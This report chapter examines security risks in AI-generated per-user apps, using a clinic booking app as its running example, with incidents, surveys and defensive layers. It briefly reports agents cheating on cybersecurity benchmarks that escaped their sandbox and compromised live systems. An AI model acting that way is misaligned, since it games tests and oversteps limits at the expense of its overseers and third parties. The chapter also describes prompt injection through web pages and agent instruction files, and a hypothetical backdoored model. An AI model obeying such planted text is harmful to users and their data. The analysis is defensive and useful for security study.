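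Most of these limits don't depend on how the clinic's code works, so an app builder's engineers can set them once for all customers. Containment therefore takes far less work per program than review.

### Five layers around the clinic's app

The first layer is isolated execution. The platform runs the clinic's app in a sandbox, a closed environment with its own files and memory. An attacker who takes over the app can't read the files of a dentist whose app runs on the same machine. If the platform also makes the app's program files read-only, a hostile upload among the referral letters can't overwrite them. But isolation doesn't protect the clinic's patients from one another, since the app can reach all their records. Sandboxes can also fail. Krentsel and colleagues mention an incident in July 2026 in which agents trying to cheat on cybersecurity benchmarks escaped their sandbox, reached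 the internet and compromised live systems.

The second layer denies network access by default. The clinic's app needs to contact its database, its sign-in service and the company that sends its text messages, so the platform allows those three destinations and blocks everything else. If one of the app's libraries is malicious, it can't send patients' records to its author's server. The rule doesn't stop the app from sending the whole appointments table to a patient, because the app still has to answer requests from patients' browsers.

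Narrow permissions, the third layer, give each part of the app only the access it needs. The part that sends reminders needs a phone number and a time, but not the reason for the visit. The part that cancels appointments doesn't need the referral letters. Agents tend to grant more access than this. *Balancing speed and safety*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that agent-generated code can default to wildcard permissions, which grant access to everything of a certain kind.

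The fourth layer keeps secrets out of the generated code. The clinic's app needs a password for the text-message company. If the agent puts it in the code of a web page, any visitor can read it. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes this exposure as a recurring pattern in vibe-coded apps. The platform can instead store the password and add it to each outgoing request, so the app never holds it.

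Limiting what a generated program can reach also helps if its code leaks. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) describes a flaw in Lovable's own access checks that a researcher made public in April 2026. With a free account and a few requests, the researcher could reportedly fetch other users' source code, database credentials and chats with the agent. Lovable first said there had been no data breach in the usual sense and users had partly misunderstood the settings for public projects. It later admitted that a change in February had accidentally reopened access to those projects' chats.

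The fifth layer, row-level security, matters most for the clinic because it deals with broken access control, the commonest kind of flaw. The database decides for each row of a table whether the person asking may read or change it. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* gives a typical rule for a table of user profiles:

`USING (user_id = auth.uid())`

Here `user_id` is the owner recorded in the row, and `auth.uid()` is the account that the sign-in service has confirmed. With the same rule on the clinic's appointments table A, a patient *u* can see only:

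visible(*u*) = { *a* in A : owner(*a*) = *u* }

If the generated code queries the whole table on a patient's behalf, the database returns only that patient's appointments. A similar rule for deletion would stop a stranger from cancelling the patient's appointment, even if the agent's only safeguard was to hide the cancel button.

The details are easy to get wrong. Reading, adding, changing and deleting can each have their own rule, so a table can block unauthorized reads and still allow unauthorized changes. The rules also apply to whole rows, so if receptionists may see an appointment but not the reason for the visit, the simplest solution is to put the reasons in a separate table that only doctors can read. Supabase, the database service that many app builders use, also issues a secret key that bypasses the rules, so they have no effect if the agent uses that key for ordinary requests.

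The layers do different things for the three commonest categories of flaw:

| Layer | Broken access control | Injection | Authentication failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution | No help within the app | Keeps an attacker's code away from other customers' apps | No help within the app |
| Network access denied by default | No help | Stops code on the server from sending records to an unlisted address | No help |
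| Narrow permissions | Limit what a faulty function can reach | Limit what an injected command can reach | Limit what a hijacked account can do |
| Secrets kept outside the code | Little help | Leave an attacker's code no passwords to copy | Prevent logins with a password found in the code |
| Row-level security | Stops most cases, if the rules are right | Limits an injected database command to rows the user may see | No help, because the database trusts the sign-in |

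Limiting what a program can reach helps least against authentication failures. If the login the agent wrote accepts any password, an attacker can sign in as a doctor, and every other layer will treat the attacker as that doctor. The best remedy is probably to use the platform's shared sign-in service instead of letting the agent write a login. Cross-site scripting is also hard to contain, since the hostile code runs in a receptionist's browser with the receptionist's access. The platform can send the browser a content security policy, which lists where a page may load code from and send data to, but this doesn't prevent the hostile code from cancelling appointments.

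### CVE-2025-48757

Supabase lets a web page query the database directly from the visitor's browser, using a public key that anyone can copy from the page. According to Wiz, this is safe with proper row-level security, because the key then only identifies the project. Without row-level security, anyone with the key has full access to the database.

*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes this fault in Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. In March 2025, Palmer found that changing one of the page's own queries returned the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script that tried the same thing on 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. It found 303 open endpoints in 170 of them (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and access keys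 for other services.

The script looked only at home pages and never signed in, so it could have missed a lot. Some of the open addresses belonged to functions that supplied keys, including one called `get_gemini_api_key`. Keeping a secret out of the code is not enough if the agent also writes a function that returns it to anyone who calls it.

Palmer and Low both worked at Replit, a competitor of Lovable, but published enough detail for others to judge their account. They say Lovable first denied the problem on social media, then deleted its posts and took the site down. The company confirmed it had received their email but didn't answer it. In April Lovable released a security scanner that checked whether a table had any row-level rule but not whether the rule was right, so a rule that let everyone read everything would have passed.

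When Palmer tested Linkable again in May, the rules seemed to work for signed-in users. But Palmer regained full access by removing the part of the request that identified the user, and could add a record marked "paid" without paying. A tester who always signed in first would have missed this.

Palmer published the vulnerability on 29 May as CVE-2025-48757, its number in a public catalogue of security flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the US government's entry, marks it as disputed. Lovable objects that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. This is hard to reconcile with the company's claim a month earlier, quoted by Semafor, that sites built with Lovable were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", although the company acknowledged at the time that a badly configured Supabase database could expose data.

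Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, also told Semafor that it is possible to connect users directly to a database safely, but that the odds of getting it right are "extremely low". In the traditional design, a server fetches the data and passes on only what each user may see. But in generated apps an agent writes the server too, and most of the broken access control that Deng and colleagues found was in server code. The server works best with row-level security behind it, so that one forgotten check doesn't expose the table.

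### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, whose founder said that AI had written all of its code. At the end of January 2026, researchers at Wiz found its Supabase key in the page's code. Exposing that key is harmless if the database has row-level security, but Moltbook's did not, so the researchers could read and change everything in it. The database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. It also held about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys.

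Moltbook's team responded quickly and fixed the problem with Wiz's help, but needed four attempts:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook |
| 23:29 | The team closes three tables, including the one with the tokens |
| 1 February, 00:13 | It closes four more, including private messages |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still edit any post |
| 00:44 | The team blocks editing |
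| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, one with 29,631 email addresses |
| 01:00 | The team closes the rest |

When a database is open by default, the person securing it has to restrict each table separately, so they must know about every table. If the tables had been private by default, forgetting one would have caused an error message instead of a leak.

### The RedAccess survey and later counts

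Some apps had no login to bypass. *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (Axios, May 2026) reported that the Israeli security company RedAccess had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. On behalf of its customers, RedAccess had been looking into employees' unauthorised use of AI. According to *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, the researchers searched Google and Bing for the app-building companies' own domains, where many of the apps are hosted, together with other search terms.

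The reports disagree on what the 5,000 refers to. PPC Land, summarising a WIRED article, describes more than 5,000 apps with essentially no security controls, of which close to 2,000 appeared to expose private data. Either way, that is at most about 1.3% of the 380,000, which include many things their owners presumably wanted to publish.

Axios independently confirmed several of the exposures, including a shipping company's app that showed which vessels were due at which ports. AnIntent's *Vibe-Coded Apps Are Leaking Corporate and Medical Data Across the Open Web* also lists internal financial information from a Brazilian bank and a British cabinet supplier's conversations with customers. It says the platforms didn't deny that the exposed apps existed. RedAccess partly blamed the default settings, because some tools made apps public unless users changed them to private. A clinic manager might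 not realise that an unlisted web address doesn't protect an app once a search engine has found it.

The database problem still appears to be common. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that the security company UpGuard could read 16,326 Supabase databases without credentials and blamed apps made by coding agents. UpGuard had checked about 300,000 websites, so the share was roughly 5%. Of the open databases, 9,104 held personal data. According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, UpGuard requested only a table called "users" from each database, so the count would have missed a clinic that had left open only a table called "appointments".

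*Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Hamburg company Crissy Field examined 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase and found that 24,664 (71%) sent database records to visitors who hadn't signed in. Some of this access is necessary, because a shop has to show its products to everyone. But 7,403 of these projects, or 21% of all those examined, sent records with email addresses. One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles.

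Neither study can show whether the exposure rate has fallen since Palmer's 10.3%, because each chose its sites and defined exposure differently. But both show that warnings and optional scanners haven't solved the problem.

### What the defaults are now

Since 30 October 2026, Supabase has made new tables available through the interface that browsers use only if somebody grants access. Such a default could have protected Moltbook, but it came too late to affect either count. Existing tables keep their old access, so the clinic's winter appointments table could stay open while the new table for referral letters starts closed.

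The new default also doesn't help if the agent responds to an error by granting everyone access. An app builder could prevent this by asking the owner to confirm that each publicly readable table is meant to be public, and refusing to publish the app until they do. The question has to be in plain language, such as "Anyone on the internet will be able to read your patients' names and appointment times. Is that right?"

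### Social.Wiki's data guard

Henderson, Klokmose and colleagues (2026, *Social.Wiki*) built a system that lets users change the code freely but never gives the code direct access to their data. The system is a collection of interactive websites that anyone can edit, as on Wikipedia, often with the help of an AI agent. A stranger might therefore have rewritten a messaging site since a user's last visit.

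Each site runs in a sandbox inside the user's browser. A separate component, the data guard, holds the credentials for the user's data. A site must send the guard a request to read a private message or post something in the user's name. The guard then shows the user a pop-up with a short summary written by a local AI model. The site receives the result only if the user agrees.

Constant pop-ups would soon lead people to click "allow" without reading, which the researchers call confirmation fatigue. Users can therefore approve all similar requests at once. Two requests count as similar if their data has the same field names and types of value, so permission to post one message covers any other message with the same structure, whatever it contains. The permission ends when the site's code changes. At the clinic, adding referral letters in spring would therefore cancel the app's old permissions,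 and somebody would have to approve them again.

The design is promising but has had little testing under realistic conditions. Social.Wiki had at least 100 users when the paper appeared, many of them friends, colleagues or participants in a hackathon. The guard is also better suited to data that belongs to one person than to clinic records. A patient can decide whether a site may post in their name, but the patient, the doctor and the clinic all have an interest in an appointment.

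Other tools for changing software rely on the existing app for protection. *Injectra* (Sun, 2026) inserts generated code into desktop programs that people already use, and it worked with all 38 programs tried. The inserted code runs in the program's own web environment, so if the program displays confidential messages, the code can probably read them without anyone's permission.

### Watching the app after release

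Containment limits the harm from a flaw but doesn't reveal it. Vendors usually find remaining faults by staged release, which gives a new version to a few users first, watches for trouble and then extends it to everyone else. If a fault affects each user with probability *q* per day and *n* users have the new version, the chance that it affects at least one of them on the first day is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

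Suppose a vendor with a million users releases a change to 1% of them, and the change has a fault that affects one user in a thousand each day. About ten of the 10,000 early users will run into it on the first day, and the vendor can then withdraw the change before the other 990,000 users receive it. If 100 patients use the clinic's app in a day, the chance that any of them runs into a fault that common is only about 10%. Even if one does, that doesn't help other clinics, because none of them has the same program. The clinic could try a new version on its staff first, but they are an even smaller group.

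An app builder can still use staged release for the parts its customers share. It might give a new model to 1% of new projects, or about 1,700 a day at Lovable's current rate. If the model left private tables open in one project out of a hundred, an automatic test with two accounts should find about 17 cases on the first day. The builder would learn that the model had got worse, but each clinic would still need its own check.

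For a single clinic's app, replayed traffic is a partial substitute. The platform records a week of requests to the winter version and copies the database from the start of that week. It then sends the same requests to the spring version in the same order, using the copy, and compares the responses. If 300 cancellations succeeded in winter and 12 of them fail in the replay, the agent has probably broken something. The copy must not be able to send real text messages, and it needs the same protection as the original because it contains real patients' data.

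Replay finds changes in behaviour, which may not be flaws. If the winter version let patients read one another's appointments, a spring version that does the same will pass, and one that fixes the flaw may look broken. A new feature, such as referral letters, also has no recorded traffic to replay. Most recorded requests come from honest patients, so the platform has to add its own attacks.

Pooled monitoring works because attackers often behave alike even when they attack different programs. Palmer's script sent much the same query to hundreds of databases. The owner of any one site would have seen a single odd request, but the company hosting the sites could have seen all the requests and blocked the sender. Without looking at the records themselves, the platform can collect simple data from every app, such as how many records each account reads, how many requests the database refuses and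 which blocked addresses the app tries to contact.

An alarm for unusual activity should go off when a patient's account that normally reads a handful of appointments suddenly reads 5,000, but it won't go off when the account reads a single appointment belonging to another patient. A platform that monitors a million apps and wrongly flags one in a thousand each day gives its staff 1,000 false alarms a day. Passing these on to the owners wouldn't help much, since the clinic's manager can't tell an attack from a busy day, and many apps have no attentive owner. wiwi warns of "zombie apps" that people build, try for a while and forget, leaving strangers' data in an online database. A platform could take such apps offline after a few months without use and ask the owner what to do with the data.

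When monitoring finds a problem, the quickest response is often rollback, or restoring an earlier version. This is easy for code but harder for data. If the clinic restores last night's database, it loses this morning's bookings. If it restores only the code, the winter version may not work with tables that the agent changed in spring, or may bring back a flaw that the spring version fixed. Rollback also can't recover records that someone has already downloaded.

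### Misuse within the permissions

All these layers restrict what a program can reach, but the clinic's app has to reach patients' records to be useful. Suppose the agent adds the reason for the visit to each reminder to make it more helpful. A sixteen-year-old's reminder then appears on a phone that the whole family can see. The app was allowed to read the reason and to send the message, so neither the network rules nor the row-level rules prevent this.

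Narrower permissions would have prevented this disclosure, because a reminder function that can't read the reason for an appointment can't put it in a message. The platform could go further by accepting only an appointment number from the function and writing the message itself from fixed text. Someone has to foresee the problem to set up these restrictions, just as someone has to state a rule before anyone can prove that a program follows it.

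The doctor's page is harder to restrict because its purpose is to show the reason for the visit. A flaw there could display one patient's reason under another patient's name, and the database would allow it because the doctor is allowed to read both. If an attacker takes over the page, the platform can at least limit how many records leave each day, perhaps to 100 for a doctor who sees 30 patients a day. Stealing 10,000 records through that doctor's account would take 100 days, which gives the clinic time to notice, but the attacker would still have 100 patients' records on the first day.

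## Attacks and repairs when no two programs are alike

An attacker who finds a flaw in a popular program can use it against everyone who runs that program. The clinic's app runs at only one clinic, so an attacker has to study it separately, and what they learn may not help them attack the dentist next door. Security researchers have argued since the 1990s that such variety protects users. How much it protects the clinic depends on how different generated programs are. Variety also has a drawback, because a repair for the clinic's app may not work on the dentist's.

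### The case for variety

When thousands of computers run nearly identical software, an attack written for one of them will probably work on the rest. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, proposed making each copy slightly different in ways that users wouldn't notice, such as by changing where it keeps its data in memory. They changed a compiler to add 8 to 64 bytes of random padding to the larger blocks of temporary memory. A known attack on a Linux printing program failed against the padded version because it had to write past the end of one such block by the right amount.

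App stores could give every user a different copy of a program, as Franz argued in *E unibus pluram* (2010). A "multicompiler" would make a new copy for each download, at an estimated 9 cents for a program as large as Firefox. Variety would also make patches safer to release. Attackers often compare a patched program with the old version to find what the patch fixed, then attack people who haven't installed it. If every copy is different, they can't easily get the old and patched versions of the same copy.

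*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the argument to Microsoft Windows, which had 94% of the US consumer market in 2002. Worms, programs that spread by themselves, had infected huge numbers of Windows computers because nearly all had the same vulnerabilities. Spare computers of the same kind don't help, because a worm can infect those too.

Schneier, a co-author of the report, later expressed doubts in *Software Monoculture* (2010). He wrote that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings and defences, so even a very successful worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Variety also requires money and expertise, and one system locked down by experts can be safer than two run by amateurs. Finally, he objected that two or three alternatives provide very little variety. Per-user software overcomes this last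 objection but makes the problem of expertise worse, since the clinic has no expert for even one program.

Neti, Somayaji and Locasto (2012) wrote that it wasn't clear how much diversity would be needed, or what kind. For the clinic, the kind matters more. Franz, and Forrest and colleagues, deliberately kept each program's behaviour the same, so their methods protect against attacks that depend on memory layout but not against flaws in the behaviour itself. If a server deletes any appointment whose number it receives, without checking who owns it, a thousand randomised copies will do the same. An agent may also write completely different code for two clinics and forget the ownership check in both.

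### Mistakes that generated programs share

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, tested whether an attacker could predict an app's hidden flaws from the features anyone can see. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, wrote 1,050 programs, mostly larger web applications such as shops and dashboards. The researchers scanned some of these programs for flaws and built a table for each model. For each of 59 features, such as a login or a file upload, the table lists the flaws most strongly associated with it:

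score = log(P(flaw | feature) ÷ P(flaw)) − penalty

P(flaw | feature) is how often the flaw occurs with that feature, and P(flaw) is how often it occurs overall. The penalty keeps a few common flaws from topping every list. In the table for Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, a function that saves a new record predicts database injection, and a checkout page predicts a server that doesn't limit repeated requests.

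The researchers then looked up the features of programs they hadn't used to build the tables. The tables predicted at least one of the CodeQL scanner's findings in 69.4% of these programs, compared with 10.1% for the same number of random guesses. They worked almost as well on kinds of application that the researchers had left out when building them, so the model, and not the type of app, must account for much of the pattern. About 20 programs were enough to build a useful table, and the main experiments, with 900 applications, cost $419.

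An attacker would still have to turn a scanner finding into a working attack, and about one in five findings failed a manual check. Almost half of the predictions from the best model's table were wrong. The attacker also has to know which model wrote the app, although app builders often leave their name in the page. Another model's table predicted a smaller share of the flaws but was still useful, which makes sense if models share many habits. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) lists the ten most common types of flaw for each of eight models, and the eight lists together contain only 11 types. The choice of test tasks may explain part of that overlap.

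Models even reuse secret keys and passwords. After a login, many web apps give the browser a token that identifies the user and their role. The server signs the token with a secret key and accepts any token with a valid signature, so anyone who knows the key can forge a token that makes them an administrator. For Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher had various models write 20,656 apps and found the key `supersecretkey` somewhere in 1,182 of them (5.7%). The most common keys differed by model. GPT-5's was `supersecretjwt`, which the researcher used to forge an administrator's token for a restaurant's ordering app. Many apps also came with the same ready-made logins, such as `admin@example.com` with the password "password".

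Invicti sells a scanner that looks for these secrets, and it tested 2025 models that wrote the apps directly from prompts, without an app builder's checks. But variety clearly gives no protection when apps share a key. An attacker can try a list of common keys on a clinic's app and a restaurant's app without knowing how either works. Invicti also found less injection than expected. Nearly all of the serious scanner warnings that the researcher checked by hand were false alarms, which is a reason for caution about Kordonsky and colleagues' scanner-based results, although their own manual check was much more favourable.

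Much of the code in these apps is also identical. Most of the applications that Deng and colleagues collected use JavaScript or TypeScript, and the most common building blocks are React, Vite and Tailwind CSS. Geer anticipated this problem in conventional software. Slashdot quotes his later warning that the monoculture had moved from Windows to widely reused components such as OpenSSL, an encryption library.

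### When a separate attack is worth the trouble

Even if the clinic's app had a flaw that no other program shares, an attacker might find it worthwhile to look. Suppose looking costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and yields something worth *V*. The attack pays if:

*p* × *V* > *c*

If an expert's day costs $800 and the expert succeeds half the time, an attack is profitable only if the records are worth more than $1,600. If an agent can do the same work for $10 with the same success rate, the records need only be worth more than $20. These prices are invented, but they illustrate how cheap attacks remove the protection that small targets used to have. Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, expects attackers to tailor attacks to each person's or company's software. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) notes that models increasingly find unknown flaws even in code that experts have already searched,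 and predicts the same for generated code.

Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026), is more hopeful. He thinks that AI could eventually favour defenders, at least for new software, because a defender who finds and repairs a flaw denies it to attackers permanently. He lists five unknowns on which this depends:

| Unknown | What would help defenders |
|---|---|
| How well AI finds flaws in programs without their source code | Attackers need the code to find much |
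| How much better AI becomes at writing secure code | New programs have no flaws that are easy to find |
| How quickly AI can write reliable patches and users can install them | Agents test each patch on a realistic copy of the system |
| How many flaws there are, how hard they are to find and how well attackers cooperate | The remaining flaws are rare and subtle, and defenders share what they find |
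| Whether attackers can manipulate the defenders' AI | Defending agents ignore hostile instructions |

He expects AI to succeed at the first soon, even without source code. The second has improved since April, although even the best models still leave many flaws in working code. He is less confident about patching than about finding flaws, because a patch requires more testing and a wider understanding of the system. He calls the fifth "a biggie" because nobody knows whether the problem of hostile instructions can be solved.

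Schneier sees two advantages in instant software: attackers usually can't get the code, and they can't reuse an attack as easily. The first advantage is weak for web apps, because Kordonsky and colleagues' method needs only what a visitor can see, and Palmer's script found exposed data in 170 Lovable projects without access to their server code. Schneier also wants defenders to share the cost of finding flaws, which conflicts with the second advantage because the more unusual a program is, the less its owner gains from other people's discoveries.

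If the flaws do recur and the app builder looks for them, it could find them before attackers do. It has the code of every app it hosts and knows which model wrote each one, while an attacker has to probe the apps from outside.

### Repairing a flaw in one clinic's app

For shared software, repair usually begins when a researcher privately tells the vendor about a flaw. The vendor writes a patch, and the flaw gets a CVE number. The public CVE entry names the product and the affected versions, so companies can check whether they run one and install the patch.

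This system is already under strain. The Taiwanese news article *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026) reports that submissions to the catalogue grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST, the US standards agency that adds details to the entries, admitted in April 2026 that it couldn't keep up. Dash writes that the routine of private reports and coordinated announcements is starting to break down because serious flaws now appear so often.

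Suppose a researcher discovers that strangers can cancel appointments in the clinic's app. There is no vendor with a security team to tell, and the manager may not understand the report or may have left. A CVE number wouldn't help other companies, because none of them has the app. Numbering every such flaw would also swamp the catalogue. If 11% of Lovable's roughly 170,000 new projects a day go live, and each has 2.13 flaws, the average for the smallest applications in Deng and colleagues' audit, that would add about 40,000 entries a day. The CVE entry for Palmer's discovery covered many Lovable sites, but no single patch could repair them, because each site had its own access rules.

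The clinic has one advantage over the users of a shared product. Aitel and Geer (2025) argue in *AI and Secure Code Generation* that AI makes patches so easy to analyse that each one publicly reveals the flaw it fixes. When someone repairs the only copy of a program, no other users are left running the flawed version.

Aitel and Geer also ask whether flaws are sparse or dense. Removing one flaw is real progress if there are six, but makes no difference if there are 6,000. The median vulnerable application in Deng and colleagues' audit had six known flaws, so repairing such applications seems worthwhile, as long as the agent doesn't add new flaws with every request.

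**Scanning every program on a platform.** An app builder can turn the clinic's flaw into a test and run it on every app it hosts. At one minute per app, 1,000 machines would need about 49 days to test 70 million projects, or about five days to test only the 11% that might be live. The builder could use Kordonsky and colleagues' tables defensively, to choose the apps most likely to have the flaw and test them first.

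Repairing the apps automatically is riskier than testing them. If an agent repairs 100,000 apps and breaks 1% of them, 1,000 owners will have an app that no longer works properly. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* cites evidence that automatic repairs are inconsistent and sometimes add new problems. The platform should therefore test each repair on a copy of the app first. If the flaw is serious, it may be better to switch off the faulty function until the repair has passed. For example, a clinic whose app normally handles cancellations can take them by telephone for a day.

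Schneier imagines a "self-healing network" in which agents do all this continuously, across commercial and generated software. He notes that licences would have to change, because vendors now decide when customers get security patches. He also suggests a market in which everyone in a repair network pays whoever finds a flaw and writes the patch.

**Regenerating the program.** The platform could instead ask a newer model to write the whole app again from the original request, so that nobody has to understand the old code. But that request is a poor record of what the app does, because the clinic has since added referral letters and perhaps a dozen small corrections, and its staff rely on details that nobody wrote down. The new app also has to work with the existing database, and will probably have flaws of its own. In Deng and colleagues' replays, a quarter of the old flaws came back when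 an agent wrote the same feature again. Regeneration makes most sense for small programs that store no data, such as a calculator for staff holidays.

Franz's diversified programs avoid this difficulty because the app store compiles them all from one source program, whereas two clinics' generated apps have no common source to correct. Each user's copy keeps the random number the compiler used to make it. To patch a copy, the store corrects the source, compiles the old and new versions with that number, and sends the user the difference.

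**Fixing a shared component.** Where apps share code, the usual system still works. If the flaw is in a sign-in service that the platform runs, one repair protects every app immediately. If it is in a library, each app has its own copy, so the platform has to find the affected apps, update the copies and check that nothing broke. Public identifiers help here because the platform can compare the catalogue with its list of each app's libraries. That list needs checking from the first day. 張 cites a warning from Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, a security research group, that models tend to choose outdated versions that were common in their training data, so a new app may start with flaws that others repaired years ago.

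### Attacking the generation pipeline

An attacker can target the pipeline that generates the programs instead of studying each program separately. The pipeline downloads other people's code, reads documents from the web and uses the same models and tools for every customer. In Deng and colleagues' audit, 28% of the applications had a flaw in how they obtained or maintained outside code, and most of these flaws were in configuration files.

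Attackers can publish malware under a package name that models tend to invent. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) looked for invented names in 199,840 pieces of Python and JavaScript code from five recent models. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names were invented. Of the invented names, 104 came from all five models, so an attacker who uses one of these doesn't need to know which model a victim uses.

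So far, few attackers seem to have exploited the package names that models invent. Within six months, someone had registered about 1% of the invented names, and names on a list the study accidentally published were no more likely to be registered than the others. But at least 23 of the names that the models suggest had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and malware appeared under one name after the tests. In January, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security registered `react-codeshift`, a name that models had apparently made up from two real packages. According to 張, 237 code repositories on GitHub downloaded it within weeks.

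Models are fairly good at rejecting a fake package name when someone else supplies it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested a model with ten requests, each naming a fabricated package. The model tried to install only one under the requested name, and a separate detector caught it. It replaced six with real packages and the other three with similar names that the researchers also considered suspicious. Ten requests is a small test, and a model may be less critical of a name it invented itself.

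The package name can also come from something the agent reads. Many websites now publish instruction files for AI agents. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that some of those on major companies' sites pointed to unregistered package names. Researchers registered one, and in less than an hour a Fortune 500 company's coding agent had contacted their server. 張 also describes a North Korean group that wrote persuasive documentation for malicious packages so that models would recommend them. Underhill's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (2026) warns of similar name-grabbing on a site where people share add-ons for AI agents.

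Hostile text can even give the agent instructions. If the clinic's agent reads a web page about sending text messages, an attacker's instruction on that page might cause it to send copies of patients' reminders elsewhere. A model receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text, and may not reliably identify which instructions it should follow.

An app builder can reduce both risks without improving the model. It can allow only packages that its engineers have approved, or refuse packages less than a few months old. Xuanwu Lab proposes checking each installation command before the agent runs it, because scanning the finished app may be too late. The builder can also separate the agent that reads web pages from the one that can install software or publish the app. Every customer's agent can use these measures, so they cost little per program.

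### Thompson's tampered compiler

The attacker might also tamper with the model or tools themselves. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how hard that can be to detect. His example has three steps:

1. Someone changes a compiler so that, when it compiles the program that handles logins, it adds a secret password that always works.
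2. They also change it so that, when it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds both changes to that version.
3. They compile this compiler once and delete both changes from its source code.

The tampered compiler inserts the secret password into every login program it compiles and copies this tampering into every new compiler it compiles. Anyone who reads the source code of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong.

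David Wheeler later developed a test that uses variety to detect this. The test starts with the compiler's clean source code *s*, the suspect compiler *A*, which was supposedly built by using *A* itself to compile *s*, and an unrelated compiler *T*. *T* compiles *s* to produce a new compiler *B*, and *B* compiles *s* to produce *C*. If *A* has not been tampered with, and compiling the same source always gives the same result, *C* and *A* will be identical bit for bit. If they differ, something is wrong with one of the tools.

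No such test exists for an AI model. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read like source code, and two untampered models will write different apps from the same request, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. A tampered model could, for instance, leave the ownership check out of medical apps, and later models trained on that code might leave it out too. This attack is easier to detect than Thompson's in one way, because the model outputs source code, where a reader can notice the missing check. But someone has to read the code, and a reviewing agent that runs on the same model may miss the same flaws.

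### What a signed build record proves

When everyone downloads the same program, users can check their copy by comparing its digest, a short code calculated from its files, with the published digest of a known good copy. Franz noted that this check stops working when every copy is unique. A signed build record can partly replace it. When the platform builds the clinic's app, it records the app's digest, the source code version, the libraries, the template and the model that wrote the code. It then signs the record with a secret key, so nobody without the key can change the record unnoticed.

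The clinic's hosting service can use the record to confirm that it is running exactly the files the platform built. An independent auditor could also rebuild the files from the source code and compare the digests. The auditor can't reproduce the source code from the manager's request, because the agent would probably write something different.

The record doesn't show that the app is safe. If the agent installed a malicious package, the record will list that package correctly. If an attacker controls the build service, the service will sign whatever the attacker makes. The approved route for publishing can also have a flaw. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes one in npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, that affected packages with 10 million downloads. Trusted Publishing was meant to make publishing safer by letting a project's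 build system release packages without a long-lived password.

Build records are more useful after something has gone wrong. Aitel and Geer recommend recording the models, prompts and datasets behind generated code, much as companies list the components of their software. If an app builder discovers that someone tampered with a template for three days, it can use its records to identify the roughly 510,000 projects that users started in that time, instead of searching all 70 million. The recorded prompts need protection, since a clinic manager may have pasted patients' names into one.

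## The case for and against automated product optimisation

So far, the clinic's app has changed only when the manager asked for a change. In automated product optimisation, agents also decide what to change, and a person might choose only the goal. The app then keeps getting new code, which could introduce flaws, even when nobody at the clinic has asked for a change.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the clinic's app builder offers such a loop, and the manager sets it to increase the share of patients who finish a booking once they have started one. One turn might go like this:

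1. The app records what patients do, such as which pages they open and where they give up.
2. An agent searches these records and finds that many patients stop at the "reason for visit" box.
3. The agent proposes letting patients skip the box.
4. A coding agent writes the change.
5. Automatic tests and a reviewing agent check it.
6. The platform gives the new version to a random half of the patients while the rest keep the old one. Product teams call this an A/B test.
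7. If more patients finish booking with the new version, everyone gets it. Otherwise the platform restores the old one.

In June 2026, Amplitude, which sells software for analysing how people use apps, described Wave, a product that automates product optimisation. Wave's agents read usage figures, recordings of users' sessions, support messages and error logs, and write up the problems they find. A language model and a classifier predict whether a person would approve each suggestion, and Wave drops or demotes those unlikely to be approved. Agents then write a plan, which goes to a coding agent or, if the work is large or sensitive, to a person. A review agent runs the changed program and compares it with the plan.

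In one case, Wave found that Amplitude's own users lost a whole chat session when they pressed "stop". Recordings showed people giving up, users complained of vanished chats in at least seven messages, and about 30% of the affected sessions ended within a minute. An agent from Cursor, a coding tool, wrote a fix that added 334 lines. Claude and Cursor reviewed it, followed by the lead engineer.

Amplitude reports that it ships about 11% of agents' suggestions in its own code, although its staff would want to do about half. *How to build a Self-improving Product* (Holmes, 2026) repeats the 11%, but the figure comes from Amplitude's post and doesn't cover its customers. The post also gives the share as "low single digits", so the 11% may be a rough estimate. Agents often proposed something that already existed or that the team didn't think was worth doing, and changes to a mature program needed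 heavy review.

When an Amplitude engineer ran the loop on a new, low-stakes app without intervening, it shipped 101 features in a week, including a model for finding mushrooms. Per-user software is usually new and has no review team, so it probably resembles this case more. Amplitude recorded each feature working, but the recordings don't show whether anyone wanted the features or whether they were secure.

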